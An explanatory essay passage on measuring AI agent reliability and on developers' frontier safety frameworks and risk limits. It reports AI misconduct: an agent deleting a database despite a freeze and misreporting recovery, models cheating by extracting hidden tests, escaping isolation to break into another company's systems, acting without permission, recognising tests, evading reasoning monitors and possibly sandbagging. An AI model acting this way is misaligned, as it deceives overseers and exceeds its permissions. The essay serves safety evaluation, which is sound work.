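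An agent can also break a rule while completing a task. In another of their examples, an airline's agent changes the right booking for the right customer but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. A test that checks only the final booking would pass this agent, though the next caller might have guessed the reference. Lemkin's freeze was even harder to test this way, because following it meant doing nothing, and a benchmark that scores completed tasks gives no credit for that.

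OpenAI has tried to rate how serious AI failures are. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, which took the professionals nearly seven hours each on average. When GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, lost the comparison, other experts rated how serious the failure was. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the failures as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

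GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work made up at most about 1.8% of everything it produced, or one piece in 55. Reviewing a piece cost $86 on average, so review pays for itself if a catastrophic mistake costs more than about $4,700, even if the reviewer catches nothing else. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the savings from AI leave out the cost of such mistakes. The severity ratings covered only GPT-5's work, so there is no human baseline, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 was also producing documents, which somebody could still reject, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts might already have acted before anyone reviewed its work.

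### How to measure reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other dangerous machines, and identified four recurring dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. Suppose it succeeds in a share p of repeated runs of one task. Its outcome consistency on that task is

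(2p − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. If p is 0.5, the score is 0, because nobody can predict the next result. An agent that always fails at a task scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. This is reasonable, because an operator who knows that an agent always fails at something can give that job to somebody else. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.04.

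Small inconsistencies add up when an agent repeats a task. If each night is independent, an agent that succeeds at a nightly task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting through eight nights without a failure (0.9⁸). By the same arithmetic, if an agent correctly refuses a false refund claim 90% of the time, a customer who submits it eight times has a 57% chance of getting it paid.

Other consistency metrics compare the steps the agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. Rabanser and colleagues accept that operators may want to ignore some of these, since a person using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

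Robustness is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers success from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. The researchers also tested the agent with failing tools and with data in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

To measure predictability, they asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a success gets a higher confidence than a failure. An agent that reports 90% on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures. The main predictability score covers both properties:

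1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 90% scores 0.91. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.99, and a person could check the doubtful cases.

Safety here has a narrow meaning, which is how often the agent breaks a stated rule and how much harm that could do. Each run with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

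1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of runs and otherwise breaks no rules scores 0.99 for safety. If it averaged 0.80 on the other three dimensions, including safety would make it look more reliable, raising its overall score to about 0.85. The researchers instead treat safety as a separate constraint that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

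Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The scale counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs gets 0.99, the same score as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. In the refund shop, however, a claim that the assistant pays repeatedly costs 150 times as much as an ordinary wrong refund. An operator therefore needs a separate count of severe violations to compare with its catastrophic-error tolerance.

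### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates airline customers asking for refunds, cancellations and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used the other 26.

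The agents attempted each task five times, with randomness turned down where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, full of the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write, and interfered with about a fifth of the tool calls. They used GPT-4o, an older model, to assess from the records of each run whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over about two years of releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where the agents use the open web and can fail in many more ways.

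Agents were still inconsistent, often failing tasks they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Five runs per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and are often lopsided by luck. This makes agents look more consistent than they are, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they are inconsistent. We can't tell whether a human clerk would be more consistent without having people do the same tasks five times.

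Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a problem in customer service, where the operator cannot control how people write.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, though most agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An operator that sends only low-confidence cases to a person may therefore be sending an almost random selection.

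Rule violations became rarer, and the newest leading models had markedly fewer than their predecessors. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the error that would worry the refund shop.

The newest models in these results were released in May 2026. The results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and scores for older models may not apply to them.

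### What 130 runs can show about severe errors

Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent that made no severe errors in those runs could still make them in about 2.3% of cases. At that rate, a shop with 50,000 refunds a year would have about 1,150 severe errors.

Even that bound assumes that repeated attempts at the same task are independent, which they are not. Counting each of the 26 different tasks only once gives an upper bound of about 11%.

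Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. Testers could have rated the severity of its failures and checked whether it still obeyed "do not delete the database" when they reworded the instruction. These tests would probably catch a frequent fault. But if the agent ignored a freeze in one run out of 1,000, testers would have an 88% chance of never seeing it in 130 independent runs, and Replit's customers would run the agent far more often than that.

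### Task length and success rate

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a research nonprofit, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It runs each agent six times on each of its software tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%. The table gives both horizons for four models, using METR's data as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026.

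| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The uncertainty is too wide to be sure that Gemini was better at the 80% level, but a buyer who compared only the 50% horizons might choose the wrong model for unsupervised work.

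Few operators would let an agent act alone if it failed one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the success curve for Claude Mythos Preview kept its shape, it would reach 99% at tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how much less work an operator can hand over when the task requires 99% success instead of 50%.

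A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's reliability can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Operators can run their own tasks several times to find out which ones the agent completes every time, and delegate only those.

The horizons have grown since the models in the table came out. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

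One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Operators also have to decide how to count cheating in their own tests. If an agent will work unsupervised, a right answer reached by a forbidden method should count as a failure.

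Ordinary work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated length of task AI could complete was 33 times what OpenAI achieved in its own work and 41 times what Google did. These are one commentator's calculations, but they give operators good reason to test an agent on their own tasks before relying on a published task-length estimate.

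### One agent in two jobs

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with less supervision. They write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". The refund shop can work out how much stricter its own requirements should be.

Suppose the agent either issues refunds alone or drafts them for a clerk to approve. When it acts alone, its error rate can be at most 0.99%, the break-even rate. When it only drafts, the clerk's check costs 1 unit, so a correct refund gains the shop 1 unit instead of 2. The clerk catches 90% of wrong drafts, and each one caught costs 2 units of extra work. The other 10% go out as wrong refunds and cost 200 units each. A wrong draft therefore costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8 units on average, and the break-even error rate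 is 1/(1 + 21.8), or 4.4%.

The shop's 500 tests gave an upper confidence bound of about 1.8% on the agent's error rate, so the agent is good enough to draft refunds but not to issue them.

The looser limit of 4.4% depends on how many wrong drafts the clerks catch. If they approve drafts out of habit and catch only half of the wrong ones, the average loss from a wrong draft is 101 units and the limit falls to 0.98%, almost the same as for an agent working alone. The shop should measure how many errors its clerks catch before relying on the looser limit.

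| Requirement | Drafts refunds for a clerk | Issues refunds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on wrong decisions | Below 4.4% | Below 0.99% |
| Reworded requests and tool failures | Measure, but no separate limit | Below 0.99% in each condition |
| Confidence scores | Optional | Must pick out likely errors, if they decide which cases go to a person |
| Skipped identity checks | Clerk confirms identity before approving | Payment system requires a completed check |
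| Repeated payments of one claim | Each payment needs a clerk's approval | Fewer than 1 in 5 million refunds, unless the payment system blocks them |

When the agent works alone, the shop needs to test it separately with tool failures, because a failure could cause the shop's worst error. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, the agent might treat the timeout as a failed payment and pay again. To show an error rate below 0.99% in each condition, the shop needs at least 300 varied requests without an error, or more if some errors occur. This testing would take a small team a few days.

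The table has no separate minimum for consistency. An agent that makes 99% of its decisions correctly must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, because (2 × 0.99 − 1)² is the lowest average possible at that success rate. The shop should still run each test several times to see whether errors are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few kinds that staff could handle instead.

The limit in the last row is the hardest to check by testing. Testing against a limit of one in 5 million would take about 15 million trials without a repeated payment, so the shop needs another way to control that error.

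### Permissions and reversible actions

The shop can make its payment system block a second payment for any order. One claim can then cost at most 200 units instead of 30,000, however badly the agent behaves. The rule is a few lines of ordinary software that engineers can inspect and test in an afternoon, and they no longer need to know how often the agent would try to pay twice.

A limit on volume also helps against errors nobody has thought of. The shop handles about 137 refunds a day, or 11 an hour if it is open for 12 hours. The payment system could suspend the agent after 20 refunds in an hour until a person had looked at them. A sudden run of wrong refunds would then cost at most 4,000 units before somebody noticed, which is still about two and a half months of gains. A thief who stayed under the limit could take more over several weeks, so staff also need to check a random sample of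 refunds.

Replit could have protected Lemkin's records in a similar way, by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on and no permission to change the live one. The freeze would then have held even if the agent ignored instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, also acted without a required confirmation and bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31. That error did less harm because the loss was limited to the price of the purchase.

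Being able to undo an agent's actions reduces the harm they cause. A shop can hold refunds for a day before the money leaves, and a file system can move deleted documents to a folder that the agent can't empty. Lemkin lost much less than he feared because the rollback worked, but he nearly didn't try it after the agent told him it was impossible. People need to know how to restore the data themselves, without relying on the agent's account of what happened, and to have practised doing it. Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, or one bad command could delete both the data and the backup.

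Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger. An agent should need a person's approval before taking such an action, and approval requests should be few enough that the person actually reads each one.

A limit works only if the agent can't get round it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it added code to its submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A limit on payments, for example, should therefore be enforced by a system that the agent has no permission to change, and security specialists should test whether the agent can get round it, as they would for a dishonest employee.

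Restrictions also make an agent less useful, since one that can't change the live database can't repair it overnight. An operator that wants overnight repairs could start by allowing only those it can reverse, and add others as it collects evidence about each one.

### Will greater capability make these tests unnecessary?

One could argue that reliability tests measure a weakness that will disappear as models become more capable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would also be perfectly calibrated if it always reported full confidence. On this view, developers should focus on capability.

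The results support part of this argument. The most capable models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated. A high enough success rate also guarantees high outcome consistency. The lowest possible consistency score is 0.04 at a 60% success rate, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. If agents reach 99% on the jobs that operators give them, a separate consistency score will add little.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is close to perfect, which agents have not achieved on realistic tasks, and that developers keep moving to harder tasks as models improve. Recent evidence supports this. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group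 Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

The objection is weakest for severe errors, because even a very high success rate doesn't usefully limit them. An agent that completes 99.9% of its tasks could delete a database in the remaining 0.1%, or break a rule during a task it completes. Operators also tend to give better agents more to do. If a new model makes severe errors a tenth as often, but the operator trusts it with accounts worth twenty times as much, the expected loss doubles. More capable models can also be harder to test, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

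An operator with a very accurate agent could reasonably drop the separate consistency score and use the time to test for severe errors and check the limits that contain them. The operator should repeat these tests whenever it gives the agent a new permission, because the earlier results come from an agent that could do less damage.

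## AI developers' limits on catastrophic risk and OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI can't foresee every task that customers will give a general model, so it can't guard against each mistake the way a shop can make its payment system block a second refund. It has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe enough to release. Developers publish rules to guide that decision for the worst harms, such as a biological attack. Some of these rules specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but researchers who assessed twelve companies' rules in 2025 found none that set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

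### Why OpenAI held the model back

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did poorly on tests of alignment, which measure how closely a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

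Jain compares the model with the previous one without saying how many dishonest reports would be acceptable. This comparison takes many tests if dishonest reports are rare. If the old model misreported its work in 1 task in 1,000 and the new one in 2, OpenAI would need about 18,500 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the two models were equally honest, that wouldn't show that the old one was safe enough.

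OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, on the 17th. According to the results quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is a milder form of the dishonesty that was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so OpenAI can't have required a new model to be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra on every test. It may have considered the omissions less serious. It may also have relied on extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says substantially reduce the omissions. To check whether the standard stayed the same, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass marks.

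Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. In addition to running alignment tests, OpenAI isolates models during research, monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### How a safety framework is supposed to work

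Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. It would begin with a risk tolerance that specifies both a severity and a probability. Because a developer has to assess the risk before releasing a model, it would also need an indicator that it can measure beforehand, usually a dangerous capability. Once a model crossed the indicator's threshold, the framework would require safeguards that meet a stated standard. If the developer couldn't meet that standard, it would stop development or release until it could.

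For example, if a model could help untrained people make a known pathogen, a framework might allow its release only when fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get that help succeed. The developer would also have to show why this limit would keep the probability of an attack below the tolerance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy European and Californian law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do.

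| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help like that in public sources, or some technical help with known methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Handles multi-step tasks, but not at an expert's level; deceives only when testers strongly prompt it |
| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade monitoring |
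| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process itself | Surpasses top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI regards the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself. One of its self-improvement thresholds is nearly quantitative. A model would cross it by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

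OpenAI has to use judgement to decide whether a model has reached most of the other tiers. It sets the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier, then considers expert testing and other evidence. As a safety margin, it treats a model as having reached the tier if it can't rule that out. It also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may find ways to get better performance from the model than the testers did.

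### GPT-6 Astra and the critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed above its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which has the same definition as tier 3 in the table. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and turned an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

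OpenAI could still release Astra after it crossed the threshold, but only with stronger safeguards. These had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking systems without anyone's permission. Other OpenAI models had already carried out such an attack during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, when they got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

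OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and respect security restrictions, and added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

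On 3 September OpenAI launched Astra for a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

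The evidence that Astra crossed the threshold is stronger than the evidence that its safeguards are good enough, because a single working attack proves that a model has the ability, while a long series of refusals doesn't prove that the next jailbreak will fail. An attacker can keep trying, but would still have to get past the other safeguards. Nobody can calculate the chance of a successful attack from these results. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but outsiders can't test that without knowing what probability OpenAI would consider too high.

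### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the median for each area and the score a company would get by copying the best framework on every criterion.

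| Area | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

None of the twelve frameworks sets a tolerance that combines severity with probability. A few put figures on severity alone. xAI's framework, for instance, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Meta describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

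These scores measure documents, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A framework can also score well with a clearly defined threshold that is far too lax. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the third-ranked framework. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether a framework deserves 18% or 30%, but the missing probabilities are harder to dispute because anyone can look for them in the text.

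Some frameworks also let a company relax its standards if its competitors do. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning is sound for one company considering its own contribution, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

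### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most powerful general models. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria. Under the code, developers must define measurable tiers for each major risk, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They define and justify the acceptable level themselves.

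Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable" levels, and it records why it accepts a risk and what could make that reasoning fail. But the part on accepting risk gives no maximum probability of harm, so a regulator could check whether OpenAI followed its procedure but would find it hard to show that OpenAI had accepted too much risk.

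California also requires large developers to publish a framework, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law could encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep jailbreaks below 1% than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

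In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss limiting the probability of harm directly, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than limiting capabilities, which worry people because of the harm they could lead to. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A written limit also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards.

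To see how a limit might work, suppose that society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes a biological attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Let N be the number of groups that try each year, s the share of them that get past the model's safeguards, and u the amount by which the model's help raises a group's chance of success. When the probabilities are small, the yearly risk is about

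N × s × u.

If ten groups try and the model's help raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point, s must be below 0.0001/(10 × 0.01), or 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, testers could show this if about 3,000 independent, realistic attempts to get past the safeguards all failed.

Nobody knows N or u precisely. Attacks like this are too rare to provide much data, and an expert's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If N and u are both ten times smaller than assumed, it would be acceptable for one group in ten to get past the safeguards. If both are ten times larger, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000, and testers would need 300,000 failed attempts. A company that wanted to release its model could choose estimates that allowed it. Aircraft engineers can't directly test whether an aircraft meets their one-in-a-billion limit either, but they can test individual parts,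 and storms aren't aimed at an aircraft's weak points as an attack would be.

For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk limits to help set their capability limits, and then decide mainly by the capability limits, which are easier to evaluate. Suppose tests in the example show that one group in 100 gets past the safeguards. Under the risk limit, the model's help may then add at most 0.1 percentage points to a group's chance of success. A trial would need thousands of participants to detect such a small effect, and nobody could ethically let them build a weapon. Developers would instead have to measure something simpler, such as how many more beginners complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help.

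The result would still depend on guesses about N and u, but readers could see those guesses. If a release is acceptable only on the assumption that no more than one group a year will attempt an attack, intelligence agencies can challenge that figure in a way that nobody can challenge the word "sufficiently". The calculation also shows which uncertainty matters most, and so where more research would be worth funding.

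### Models that recognise a test

Tests support a release decision only if a model behaves in use as it did in the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reports.

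Suppose a model would misbehave in a share m of tasks, but recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers then observe a misbehaviour rate of only

(1 − r)m.

If the true failure rate m is 1% and the model recognises a share r of 90% of the tests, testers observe a failure rate of only 0.1%. Recognition also raises the upper confidence bound. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1%. If the model recognised 2,700 of those tests, only the other 300 provide evidence, and the bound is 1%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no bound. Testers can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra's perfect record in the test based on the Hugging Face break-in could therefore reflect better training, recognition of the trap or both.

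Developers look for hidden motives in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but this check is becoming less reliable. In excerpts from its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade the programs that monitor their reasoning, though mainly when testers told them to. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra violated fewer restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

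Capability tests have the same weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on one and appear to be below a threshold that it has crossed. In a passage that Transformer quotes, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This doesn't mean that Astra did so, and its very high cybersecurity scores suggest that it wasn't hiding much in that area. But a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model can't fake a working attack.

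Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using real tasks. AI Brief (2026) describes an OpenAI method that simulates a model's release using past conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and found that its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the true figure would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. That is accurate enough to catch common faults before release. But a fault that never appeared in 1.3 million conversations could still occur 2,300 times in a billion, and everyday conversations give a model few opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

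### Who may decide how much risk the public bears

OpenAI itself decides whether to release a model, with recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group. There is some reason to give a developer this role, because it knows its model better than outsiders do. The decision on GPT-6.1 also shows that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety, although Zeff calls this rare.

But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing $200 billion has an expected loss of only $200 million. If the release earns it $500 million, its owners gain, while other people bear an expected loss of $800 million. The release might still be worthwhile if it brought the public more than that in new medicines or better defences against cyberattacks,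 so the right tolerance isn't necessarily zero. But the owners' profit doesn't show whether the release is worthwhile for everyone else.

The developer also helps decide which risks to count. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a major risk in its Preparedness Framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because it is hard to test for before release. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers, though OpenAI still prefers to address it mainly by monitoring models after release. So regulators already influence which risks are listed, even where they let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

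OpenAI has asked governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen public institutions that can test models before release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards. The company has also let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside it to assess its models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The industry needs such checks, because seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed don't mention internal audit. But verifying that a model meets OpenAI's standard does not show that the public would accept that standard.

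Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk. Regulators may lack the developers' expertise, and rules can become outdated between models. These are good reasons to let developers propose the tests and update them often, but weaker reasons to let them choose the acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack. What is acceptable depends on what people are willing to bear and needn't change with every model. Even a national regulator has an incomplete mandate, because an attack could kill people in countries that had no part in the regulator's decision.

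A regulator can also limit the total risk from all developers, which no single company can do. If the public tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year from all models together, and ten developers each had five models in use, an equal share would be 1 in 500,000 per model. British regulators divided Concorde's overall limit among its possible failures in much the same way. A developer that met a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of its models might consider itself careful, but if all ten did the same, the total risk could be as high as 1 in 200 per year.
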